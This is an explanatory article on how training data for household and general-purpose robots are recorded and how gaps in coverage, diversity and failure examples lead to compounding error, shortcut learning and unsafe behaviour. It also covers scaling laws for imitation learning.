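# Training data for safe robots: coverage, diversity and the limits of real-time processing

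## What a robot's training data contain and what safety asks of them

Robot training data are recordings of physical tasks from which a computer program learns to control a robot. Older robots did not need them. Most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What “Safe Robot” Means*, 2026), and engineers can program a single job by hand. Nobody can write out the motions for a kitchen where the cups, the light and the people change from day to day, so developers of household robots record people doing chores and use a learning algorithm to extract the behaviour. The resulting program, called the policy, turns what the robot senses into what it does next.

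Language models learned from text that people had already written. Potter observes in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that no comparable public collection of robot data exists, so people have to create most of it deliberately. What they record and what they leave out affect how the robot later behaves around people.

### From a demonstration to a policy

Suppose someone wants a robot arm on their kitchen counter to carry mugs of tea to the table. A person first steers the arm through the job by moving a small replica of it, or a virtual-reality controller, and the real arm follows. Engineers call this teleoperation. A recording of one carry, from reaching for the mug to releasing it, is a demonstration, which dataset builders also call an episode or trajectory.

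While she steers, a computer records images from cameras above the counter and on the robot's wrist, and angles from sensors in its joints. It also stores the movement she commanded, the written instruction ("put the mug on the table") and a timestamp for each reading. At 30 readings a second, a 20-second carry produces 600 rows of data. Sensors in the wrist or fingertips may add force and touch, but they are often missing. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists no contact sensing for seven of the seventeen collections of demonstrations it compares. This matters when the robot carries tea, because a mug that has begun to slip can look just like one held firmly.

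Timestamps matter because a camera image that arrives late pairs each movement with an out-of-date mug position, and the policy learns the wrong pairing. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, converted 10,207 hours of robot recordings into one format and checked them frame by frame. To compare the commanded motion with the measured motion, they had to allow for an offset of up to 15 frames either way, which is half a second at 30 frames a second. Their checks flagged 135 hours, about 1.3 per cent, most often because the recorded position of the hand did not match the position implied by the joint angles. A recording can pass these checks even if the robot spilled the tea, because they test only whether the numbers are consistent.

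Training by imitation then goes through the rows, giving the policy the images, joint angles and instruction from one moment at a time. The policy produces a movement, and the algorithm compares it with the movement the person made and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the difference. In the simplest version, training minimises the sum over all rows of ‖π(oₜ, instruction) − aₜ‖², where π is the policy, oₜ is the observation at time t and aₜ is the recorded movement. This is behavioural cloning, the most common form of imitation learning. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes policies for a two-armed robot that take in three small camera images, 14 numbers for the state of the joints, and the instruction. In a single computation, they return the next 30 joint positions, an "action chunk" that covers one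 second of movement.

Reinforcement learning can build on demonstrations or work without them. The policy tries movements, a score called the reward goes up when the mug reaches the table, and the algorithm makes high-scoring movements more likely. Early training with hot tea would be slow and dangerous on a real arm, so developers often use a simulator, where many copies of the arm can run at once. Errors in how the simulator models sliding and spilling then carry over into the policy, as do any faults that the person who wrote the reward forgot to penalise.

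Many general-purpose policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web pictures and text to answer questions about images, and train it further on robot recordings. RT-2, from 2023, represented movements as tokens, the units in which such a model already handles words, so that knowledge from the web could carry over into control, as Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues recount in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (2026). Allshire and colleagues built a VLA that joins a movement generator of 42 million parameters to a vision-language model of 4 billion. About 99 per cent of its parameters were therefore trained on text and images before being used to control a robot.

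Developers commonly split training on robot data into stages as well. Pretraining uses a broad mixture of robots, places and tasks. Fine-tuning, or post-training, then concentrates on one robot or one job, such as making the tea. *PRIME W0* (2026) describes one mixture of about 10,000 hours: 60 per cent from steered robots, 30 per cent from handheld devices and 10 per cent from simulation. In language models, much of the safe behaviour comes from the later stage. According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), robotics still puts most of its effort into pretraining, and it is an open question how far later training can make a robot safer at particular tasks without eroding its general competence.

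### Where the recordings come from

Data recorded on a robot match that robot best but cost the most to collect. Ye and colleagues order data sources by this trade-off, with each step away from the real robot making data easier to collect but leaving out some information.

When a person steers a robot, the recording pairs images with commands that the same robot can execute again. Each hour of recording requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful for training. For BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), people steered Unitree G1 humanoids through chores in real homes in Southeast Asia. Each episode contains stereo video from the head and wrists, the state of 29 joints, motion-sensor readings, and labels for the steps of the task. The published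 list of data streams includes neither force nor touch.

Handheld and wearable devices collect training data without a robot. The usual design, based on the Universal Manipulation Interface of 2024, is a gripper with a camera on it that a person carries and operates by hand. It records the gripper's path and when it closes, and can be used in any kitchen a person can enter. The data do not show how a robot's joints and motors behave, and position tracking can degrade when the gripper moves fast or something blocks the camera.

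Video of people, usually from a camera on the head, is far more plentiful. Imitation needs observations paired with actions, but in Karcini and colleagues' formal description, video supplies only the observations. Software can estimate how the hands moved and translate that into robot motion. But the hands tend to hide the point of contact, and ordinary video is not enough to determine how hard they gripped.

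Simulation doesn't fit neatly into this order, because it provides actions that a robot can execute, along with exact positions and contacts that are hard to measure with real sensors. Once someone has built the scene, an extra hour of data costs almost nothing. But the simulated physics is approximate, and least accurate where objects touch. Wang and colleagues conclude that only trials on a real robot can test whether the resulting behaviour is physically feasible.

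Cars and delivery robots produce driving logs that record camera images, speed, the driver's steering and braking, and often radar or laser-scanner readings. These logs capture real traffic and accumulate quickly. However, ordinary driving contains few crashes, and a log of a driver braking can't show what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked. FrodoBots-Mini-4K, which BitRobot's *RoboCap Origami 500* lists among related datasets, is a small, open counterpart to the company logs, collected from steered pavement robots.

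Open collections of robot data have grown fast. Karl Pertsch, an organiser of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that around 2023 the largest robot datasets used in research held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment pooled recordings from 21 institutions, most of them made in laboratories. For DROID, which became one of its major components, 50 collectors gathered data across three continents, including in students' homes.

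| Dataset | Contents | Size | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 22 types of robot | About 2,000 hours; 1 million or more trajectories, or 2.4 million | Davison; Wang and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| DROID | Steered single arm | 350 hours; 76,000 successful trajectories, plus 16,000 failed | Ye and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| AgiBot World Beta | Steered two-armed robot | 2,976 hours; 1 million trajectories | Ye and colleagues |
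| ABC-130K | Steered pair of arms | 3,553 hours; 134,806 episodes | Allshire and colleagues |
| ABC-Sim | Steered arms in simulation | 400 hours | Allshire and colleagues |
| HIW500 | Steered humanoid in homes | Over 500 hours | BitRobot |
| YUBI | Handheld grippers | 8,400 hours; 1.2 million episodes | Wang and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | First-person video of people | 100,405 hours | Ye and colleagues |
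| FrodoBots-Mini-4K | Steered pavement robots | About 4,000 hours | BitRobot |

These figures are hard to compare. The two trajectory counts for Open X-Embodiment differ by about a factor of two, and trajectories vary in length between datasets. Dividing hours by trajectories gives an average of about 17 seconds for DROID and 95 for ABC-130K. Private collections may be much larger. Scale AI, which sells training data, told Davison that it had gathered more than 100,000 hours of robot data within a year. The number of hours also doesn't indicate what the robots were doing. Ye and colleagues find that existing datasets remain concentrated on short tasks with little contact, such as picking up an object and putting it down, and that including many different tasks does not by itself correct this.

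### Success, safety and two kinds of hazard

A robot can fail at a task without harming anyone, and it can complete a task unsafely. For example, the arm might stop halfway and set the tea down on the counter, which fails the task but leaves nobody worse off. It might also deliver the mug by swinging it over a toddler's head, which counts as success even though it endangers the child.

The usual measurements do not separate harmless failures from harmful ones. In 50 trials of each task, one of the policies that Allshire and colleagues tested put all the plastic bottles into a bin about 73 per cent of the time and turned all the mugs the right way up 2 per cent of the time. Because this score counts only full completion, it treats a mug left upside down the same as a mug knocked to the floor. A robot can also do damage while completing its task. Sinha and colleagues describe one that picks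 up a bag of crisps as asked but crushes the contents with its grip. The training objective in plain imitation also ignores harm, since it penalises a deviation of one centimetre equally over an empty counter and beside somebody's hand.

Reliability figures need the same care. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99 per cent of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are.

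Roboticists have long worked on physical hazards such as collisions, falls, dropped objects and excessive force. Engineers define a set of unsafe physical states of the robot and its surroundings, which the robot has to avoid. A semantic hazard arises from what things are rather than where they are. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a blanket on a space heater and an uncut blueberry in the hands of a one-year-old. In the tea-carrying kitchen, scalding a hand through a clumsy approach is a physical hazard, while smoothly handing the mug to a toddler who reached for it is a semantic one. There is no sharp line between the two kinds. Hazards vary in how much judging them depends on context and in how long the harm takes to arrive; a blanket on a heater may do nothing for an hour. Semantic hazards are also far harder to list, and Sinha and colleagues think a full list is infeasible.

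### What "enough data" could mean

A claim that training data are sufficient has to specify the robot's operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which it will work, such as places, lighting, speeds and people present. Standards call this the operational design domain. A dataset's coverage is the share of relevant situations, actions and outcomes that it contains. Diversity is how much its examples differ from one another. Representativeness is how closely its frequencies match those in the operating domain. Completeness is whether it includes every relevant part of that domain, however rare.

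Suppose the arm's operating domain has four conditions. The mug is empty on 70 per cent of trips, holds a cold drink on 25 per cent and a hot one on 4.9 per cent; on the remaining 0.1 per cent it holds a hot drink and a child stands within reach. Two outcomes matter in each condition, a clean carry and a slip that the arm corrects, so there are eight combinations to cover. Four developers each record about a thousand carries.

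| Recordings | Coverage | Diverse | Representative | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty mugs of a thousand designs, all clean carries | 1 of 8 | Yes | No | No |
| One mug, one route, all clean: 701 empty, 250 cold, 49 hot | 3 of 8 | No | Yes | No |
| One mug, one route, all clean: 250 in each of the four conditions | 4 of 8 | No | No | Yes |
| One mug, one route, clean carries and corrected slips in equal numbers, no child | 6 of 8 | No | No | No |

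The dataset with the best coverage lacks the one condition in which a slip could scald a child. The coverage count treats all eight combinations equally, but a safety engineer could instead weight them by potential harm and might find that the two missing combinations outweigh the other six. Random sampling could also miss this condition. If a child is present in one carry in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand carries from daily use has about a 37% chance of including no child (0.999 to the power 1,000 is about 0.37). The manufacturer could instead specify that the robot operates only when no child is in the room. Three conditions would then be enough for a complete dataset, but a person or device would have to keep the child out.

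People who build and study these robots disagree about how to deal with gaps in the training data. Some would gather far more data, and more varied data, expecting a policy trained on enough of it to behave sensibly in kitchens that nobody recorded. Others would define the operating domain first and then measure which parts of it the data cover. A third group thinks flawless demonstrations teach too little about danger, and would deliberately record failures and recoveries. The rest accept that the data will always have gaps, and rely on limits enforced while the robot runs, such as a separate program that blocks an unsafe movement before the arm makes it.

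## How gaps in the data lead to unsafe behaviour

A policy trained by imitation produces a movement for every image it receives, including images unlike anything in its training data. The simplest training objective doesn't teach it to slow down or stop when a situation is unfamiliar. In a situation the data doesn't cover, the arm carrying the tea still moves according to the patterns the policy learned elsewhere. This can go wrong in at least four ways, each of which needs different data to fix.

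### Compounding error

Suppose the person who recorded the mug-carrying demonstrations always gripped the middle of the handle, and the trained policy grips it a centimetre too high. The mug then hangs at a slight tilt, which no demonstration shows, so the policy's next movement is more likely to be wrong, and the one after that even more likely. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that an early error can have no visible effect until a later contact. Here, the arm could spill tea over somebody's hand when it sets the mug down.

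Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different movement from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator encountered. Let T be the number of steps, and let the penalty for each bad step be at most 1. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most ε × T². Roughly, the chance of a first mistake somewhere in the task is at most εT, and after it the policy may go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

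A policy that agrees with the demonstrator 99.9 per cent of the time has ε = 0.001, and ten seconds of carrying at 30 movements a second gives T = 300. The bound on the expected number of mistakes is then 0.001 × 300² = 90, so the policy could, at worst, spend 30 per cent of the carry doing the wrong thing. If every mistake left the arm in a familiar situation, the expected number would be 0.001 × 300 = 0.3.

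*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) notes that some problems do behave this way. It gives an exact formula for one of them, a sequence-prediction task. With the numbers above, the formula gives about 37 mistakes, still more than a hundred times 0.3. The paper also shows that if the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, and the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it gets *itself* into, the total extra cost is at most uTε, or 1.5 with u = 5. Ordinary demonstrations don't contain those situations, so methods such as DAgger collect corrections in them.

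Theorists have since asked whether the quadratic bound is realistic. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can beat it without further assumptions, even one that can query the demonstrator during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then found conditions under which total error grows only in proportion to T. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, some setting of those parameters must reproduce the demonstrator exactly, and the demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same situation. Training must also use the log loss, which penalises the policy according to how improbable it rated the recorded movement. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, error did not increase with task length once they had scaled the score for length. Quadratic growth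 can return when the demonstrator responds differently to the same situation, as people steering a robot arm do.

The analysis by Foster and colleagues relies on the policy matching the demonstrator's choice exactly most of the time. A program choosing among words or buttons can do that, but a robot choosing a joint angle can only come close. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which the error then grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grew by 2 per cent per step would reach about 38 centimetres after 300 steps.

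The result is surprising because these systems are stable, meaning that they damp out disturbances when left alone. The demonstrations fit two different systems equally well, but the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. A policy that imitates the corrections without information about which system it is controlling can therefore amplify its own errors. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

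The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the present situation, one movement at a time, and many current robot policies don't work like that. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without the policy's feedback. They argue that an arm receiving target positions usually meets this condition, because a fast low-level controller holds it to each target. For systems that are not stable by themselves, such as a balancing humanoid, no change of algorithm is enough and the data have to change. One way is to add small random disturbances while the demonstrator acts, so that the recordings show how to get back on course. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly find that plain imitation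 works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

Demonstrations may cover the expert's behaviour as fully as possible by the standard theoretical measure, yet the robot's error may still grow rapidly because the data leaves out situations just outside the demonstrated paths. A thousand perfect demonstrations of carrying a mug, with hot and cold drinks and with and without a child in the room, include no examples of a tilted mug. Other things can also push the arm off those paths, such as a safety filter that overrides one of its movements.

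The encouraging experiments also warrant caution. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) judged the usual imitation benchmarks too simple to produce the harder kinds of compounding error that real robots meet. A simulated walker that stays on course shows that quadratic growth in error is avoidable, but it is weak evidence that a robot in a kitchen would avoid it.

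### Shortcut learning

Spencer and colleagues also describe policies that learn to rely on their own previous actions. People move smoothly, so their last movement predicts the next one very well, and a policy can get a low training error by continuing what it was already doing. A robot at the kitchen counter would then keep moving when a child steps in. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a feature that correlates with the right movement in the training data but isn't the reason for it.

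The most detailed study of how robot datasets encourage shortcut learning is *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three reached for a cola can. The spoon task was in one of the collection's component datasets and the can was in another, and the policies followed visual cues instead of the instruction.

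To see why, the researchers measured the variety within 27 of the component datasets. They used two pretrained vision models to convert the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length one. The similarity of two images with lists x and y is exp(−t‖x − y‖²), where t sets how near the images must be to count as similar. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly drawn episodes, so it is 1 if every episode opens on the same view and 100 if the average similarity is 0.01. They compared images across datasets in the same way to measure disparity, and did the same for the written instructions using a language model's features.

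The components were narrow and differed greatly from one another. All were much less diverse than standard image collections, and even DROID fell short by several orders of magnitude. Most contained fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 task instructions, 165 appeared in more than one component. On a map of image similarity, ordinary photo collections overlap, while the robot datasets form separate clusters. The measure is limited because a first image shows little about how varied the movements or object positions were, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure those precisely.

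Training on narrow, separate datasets creates shortcuts because the features of each dataset occur together. Suppose two datasets of equal weight share no objects and no camera positions. Xing and colleagues calculate how well the camera position predicts the object, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), as 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of objects and camera positions within the two datasets, in bits. With one object and one camera position in each dataset, C is 0 and the score is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction and rely on the camera position. With four equally common objects and four equally common positions in each, C is 8 and the score falls to one third. Overlap also helps, because the upper limit on the link between camera position and object falls as the datasets share more, reaching zero when they share everything.

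Experiments supported this. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the group built training sets from two halves, each pairing certain object positions with certain camera angles, and then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When each half covered a narrow range of camera angles and the two ranges were far apart, all three models relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. One was π0, a VLA already trained on large collections of robot data. Widening the range of camera angles in each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut and then raised the success rate. More object positions helped the two models that take instructions, but not the one that works from images alone.

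More variety could also do harm. When the group raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, the angle alone identified the task, and one model's success on the swapped tests dropped to zero.

They repeated the test on a real arm with π0, using 40 demonstrations. The left camera filmed 20 of moving a tissue bag, and the right camera filmed 20 of moving a snack bag. People watched the trials and scored each from 0 (followed the instruction) to 1 (clearly took the shortcut).

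| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object appears under both cameras, so the policy can no longer choose its action from the camera view alone. When recording more data is impractical, software can generate the missing camera views or paste objects into each other's scenes. In a separate test, swapping objects cut the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. These experiments were small, with ten trials per condition, and nobody has yet shown that such editing works on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment. Xing and colleagues also did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from that collection.

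The danger is easy to miss when checking a dataset. Suppose the tea-carrying team recorded hot drinks in the evening under a yellow lamp and cold drinks in daylight. The data would include both drinks and both kinds of light, but no hot drinks in daylight. A policy could learn to move gently only under yellow light, and then handle a hot drink too roughly during the day.

A policy can learn to ignore instructions for a similar reason. *APT* (2026) shows that if the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, the instruction can add at most ε of information about the movement. A policy that ignores language can therefore have a training loss at most ε higher than one that uses it. The policy that ignores language is also simpler, so training tends to find it first. If a mug is always the only object on the counter in the training data, the policy can fit that data without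 learning what "mug" or "not that one" means.

### Missing consequences

A dataset might hold thousands of images of a full mug near the edge of the counter, all followed by somebody picking it up slowly. The scene is well covered, but the recordings don't show what happens if the arm jerks the mug or lets go early. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate gap that neither visual diversity nor dataset size removes.

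Gaps in the data matter most for robots that plan with a world model, a program that predicts what will follow from a given action. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models Dream of Success* that if each situation appears with only one action, a model can fit every recorded outcome without learning what a different action would have done. If the recorded outcomes are mostly successes, the model may predict success for everything. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such models, the robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video shows a clean lift.

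To measure the problem, Xu and colleagues altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip, releasing early or tilting the wrist, and ran them in simulation to see which failed. A model given extra training on the official data valued about 80 per cent of the 484 failed movements above 0.5. It was no better than chance at ranking a success above a failure. Adding altered runs with their true outcomes to the training data cut the share of failures valued above 0.5 to between 30 and 43 per cent in four separately trained models. On a real arm moving a cup, success-like predictions for failing movements fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

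Training on altered demonstrations helped a model separate good actions from bad ones far better than training on the same number of failures collected by running the policy (a gap in predicted value of 0.124 against 0.014). This fits the diagnosis, because an altered demonstration shows a different action from the same starting point. However, the repair was only partial, and one model began to flag more successful movements as failures (38 per cent instead of 31). On another group of tasks, the model rated failures low, as it should, but only because it rated nearly every success as a failure too.

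The predictions seem to be weakest for contact. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when contact fails, as when a grasp slips, pretrained world models barely outperform a prediction that nothing changes. A planner makes this worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted result, and so tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates. If the model's training data contains no spills, the planner can rate the fastest route to the table as the best one, even if it risks a spill.

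### Success-only data

If a child walks in while someone is steering a robot arm to carry a mug to a table, the operator stops, and the interrupted episode is probably deleted. The remaining episodes all end with the mug on the table, so the policy has no example of stopping halfway, asking whether to continue or backing off. The DROID dataset keeps failed attempts, but in those the operator was trying to finish the task, not choosing to stop.

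Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested what happens when a policy has to abandon a task. They used several existing methods to train a VLA not to perform a simulated task, such as switching on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack. Then they let the original policy begin the task and handed control to the retrained one partway through. Some of the retrained policies avoided turning on the stove when they started from the beginning, but turned it on in nearly every trial after an early handover and in every trial after a later one. Others left the bottle task unfinished by dropping the bottle.

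Their own method adds examples of stopping, which pair images from all stages of the forbidden task with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. Across three groups of tasks, the share of forbidden tasks completed after a handover fell from 99.7 to 1.3 per cent, with no dropped objects recorded. When they left those examples out and continued training only on permitted tasks, the policy still completed the forbidden ones 99.7 per cent of the time in one group and 100 per cent in another. Training on the stopping examples alone left a policy that could no longer do any permitted task.

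All of this took place in simulation, and someone had to name the forbidden task beforehand. Liu and colleagues also restricted the method to tasks where holding still, as scripted, had proved safe. Holding still is a good response when the arm is carrying a wine bottle, but an arm holding hot tea over a toddler needs to have learned to back away. Asking a question is even harder to record, because the demonstration must also include someone's answer.

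### Telling a data gap from a model fault

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose assigning a failure to the earliest point at which safety-relevant information went wrong, and add that a collision alone cannot establish where that was. If a robot spills a drink because its data never showed what a sudden movement does to a full mug, the failure is a data gap, even if it first becomes visible as a bad plan or a burn. But the same spill can happen when the data is adequate. The model may have lost a child's hand when it compressed the image, because the hand rarely affected average accuracy, or it may have used the child's position from ten seconds earlier. It may also have predicted the spill correctly and passed the prediction to a planner whose scoring ignored spills, or the plan may have been sound and the motors too slow to carry it out. More recordings of children would do little to fix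 the planner's scoring or the motor delay.

Some tests can narrow it down.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy on unused demonstrations with behaviour on the robot | Accurate on recordings, drifts in use | Compounding error |
| Change an irrelevant feature and keep the required movements familiar | Fails only after the change | Shortcut |
| Run several actions from one starting point and compare with the predictions | Predictions barely differ, outcomes do | Missing consequences |
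| Interrupt the task halfway | Finishes anyway, or drops the object | No examples of stopping |
| Train a different model on the same data | The failure disappears | Model fault |

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how to do the second test without unfamiliar movements confusing the result. In its training data, instructions about a red object were paired with a downward movement. The test moved the red object to the top, so the policy had to reach upwards. It could already make that movement, so a failure had to have another cause. The policies did respond to instructions, but their accuracy varied sharply between layouts, as one would expect if they had associated words with familiar positions.

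The last test in the table does not cleanly separate data gaps from model faults. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that VLAs built on different vision-language models differ substantially in how readily they learn visual shortcuts. Changing the training method often removed the shortcuts entirely, without any new recordings. *LangForce* (2026) also improved how well policies follow instructions by changing the training objective. Xing's group, however, removed a shortcut by adding data without changing the model. Whether a team treats a failure as a data gap or a model fault can therefore depend on which of the two it is free to change.

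A controlled comparison is more useful evidence for safety: add the missing examples, keep everything else the same, and see whether the dangerous behaviour goes away. The experiments with stopping and with altered demonstrations did this, and in both, changing the data changed the behaviour. If the behaviour persists, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests looking at how much history the policy receives, how long its action chunks are, how it was trained and whether conditions have changed since. The same question of cause arises with robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses on public roads. Better training cannot yet replace the missing recordings. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to resist shortcuts. It beat the strongest alternative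 by 11.4 percentage points, but the policy still failed about 31 per cent of the time on a benchmark of visual changes.

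## The case for more and more varied experience

The simplest remedy for missing recordings is to make more of them. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, is taking this approach and has committed more than $1 billion over twelve months to data and computing. According to its *Introducing Index*, Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs, and its app has reached 108 countries. Each new person brings different rooms, objects and habits, a kind of variation that Figure calls "nearly impossible to define upfront".

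An engineer listing hazards for the tea-carrying arm would write down the toddler and the hot drink, but probably not a phone cable looped through the mug's handle. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, point out that most situations are individually rare but together make up a large share of what a robot meets. A big enough record of ordinary life includes them without anyone having to list them. If a cable catches a mug once in every 10,000 hours of kitchen activity, 500,000 hours of recordings should contain about 50 cases.

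Varied experience can also teach a policy about physics. Someone who has carried soup and full buckets knows roughly how to carry a vase of water, because liquid in an open container sloshes whenever the container stops suddenly. A policy trained only on mugs can get by with memorising a path, but one trained on hundreds of containers does better if it learns what they have in common, and that knowledge should carry over to containers that weren't in its training data. Generalist, a company that trains general-purpose robot policies, applies this to safety in its announcement of *GEN-1* (2026), arguing that physical experience lets a robot recover from the unexpected "before it gets much worse", without a person constantly stepping in to prevent irreversible failures.

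Supporters disagree about how much volume alone helps. Felix and Yanase argue that volume makes a robot reliable in the situations its data already cover, while variety determines which situations those are. In their view, more hours from the same collectors extend coverage only slowly, because those people keep recording in settings they can foresee and reach. Both work for a company developing a cheap robot for outside developers to teach, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They propose a sensible test, fixing the number of samples and varying the number of contributors, environments and objects, but have not yet reported results.

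### What a new environment is worth

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), a group led from Tsinghua University, had already run a narrower version of that test in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat.

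For each task, the researchers made three collections: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments each with its own object. They recorded about 120 demonstrations per object or environment. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects or environments, using between a small fraction and all of the demonstrations, and tested the policies with objects or in places that were not in the training data. Testers gave each step of a task up to three points and picked the next policy to run at random so that they could not favour one.

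Variety in the training data clearly mattered more than the number of demonstrations. With eight training objects, the average score on unfamiliar objects passed 0.8 out of 1, and with 32 it passed 0.9. Unfamiliar environments were harder, but adding environments to the training data helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, scores levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The group then tried this approach on folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5 and 90 per cent of trials across eight new environments.

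The shortfall from a perfect score followed roughly a power law:

1 − score ≈ β × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of training objects, environments or pairs, β is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the error falls. Under such a law, every doubling of N removes the same fraction of the remaining error. With an exponent of 0.5, each doubling removes about 29 per cent, and cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data (10^(1/0.5)).

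| Exponent | Data needed to cut error tenfold | Data needed to cut error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

Suppose the tea-carrying policy has trained in 32 kitchens and fails on 10 per cent of carries. With an exponent of 0.5, it would need 3,200 kitchens to reach 1 per cent and 320,000 to reach 0.1 per cent. Lin and colleagues made a similar forecast for the computer mouse, predicting that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 environment-object pairs, when 32 pairs had given about 0.93. Using 37 times as many pairs would therefore cut the shortfall from a perfect score roughly sevenfold, which implies an exponent of about 0.5.

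They did not test the forecast, which rests on six data points. They also recognise that some error may remain however much data anyone collects, but six points were too few to estimate how much. For safety, this remaining error could matter more than how quickly error falls as data is added. If it is one failure in a thousand, collecting data from more kitchens will not bring the policy down to one in a hundred thousand.

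The advice to seek variety also needs a qualification. Lin and colleagues trained one policy per task, so a new room could not indicate which task the robot was meant to do. In a dataset of many tasks, the room can indicate the task, and the policy may learn to use it as a shortcut.

### Half a million hours

Generalist pursued the same idea with far more data in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), pretraining a model on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of this data, then fine-tuned them on the same 16 groups of tasks. More pretraining data lowered the error in all 16 groups, following a power law. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

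The error in that law measures the gap between the movement the model predicts and the movement the person made, not how often a robot fails or injures someone. Lin and colleagues found that errors of this kind often didn't track performance on a real robot. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, in which models with more pretraining completed more tasks. The highest success rates, up to 99 per cent in some cases, came from adding ample task-specific recordings to the full pretraining set.

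Generalist also concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, though its published figures support this only modestly. In its comparison of eight pretraining sets, free-form "do-anything" recordings from one supplier gave prediction errors at most about 1 per cent lower than that supplier's recordings of specific tasks.

GEN-1 followed five months later, with more than 500,000 hours. People wearing low-cost devices recorded the pretraining data, which included no robots at all. About one hour of robot data per task then had to teach the model both the task and the robot's body. Generalist gives these success rates:

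| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns give better evidence that data helps, because they compare GEN-0 with a version of itself that had no pretraining. The difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1 has several causes. Generalist roughly doubled the data but also improved the pretraining and fine-tuning methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model computes movements while the robot runs. The company acknowledges that some tasks it attempted fell short of 99 per cent and that some jobs need a higher rate.

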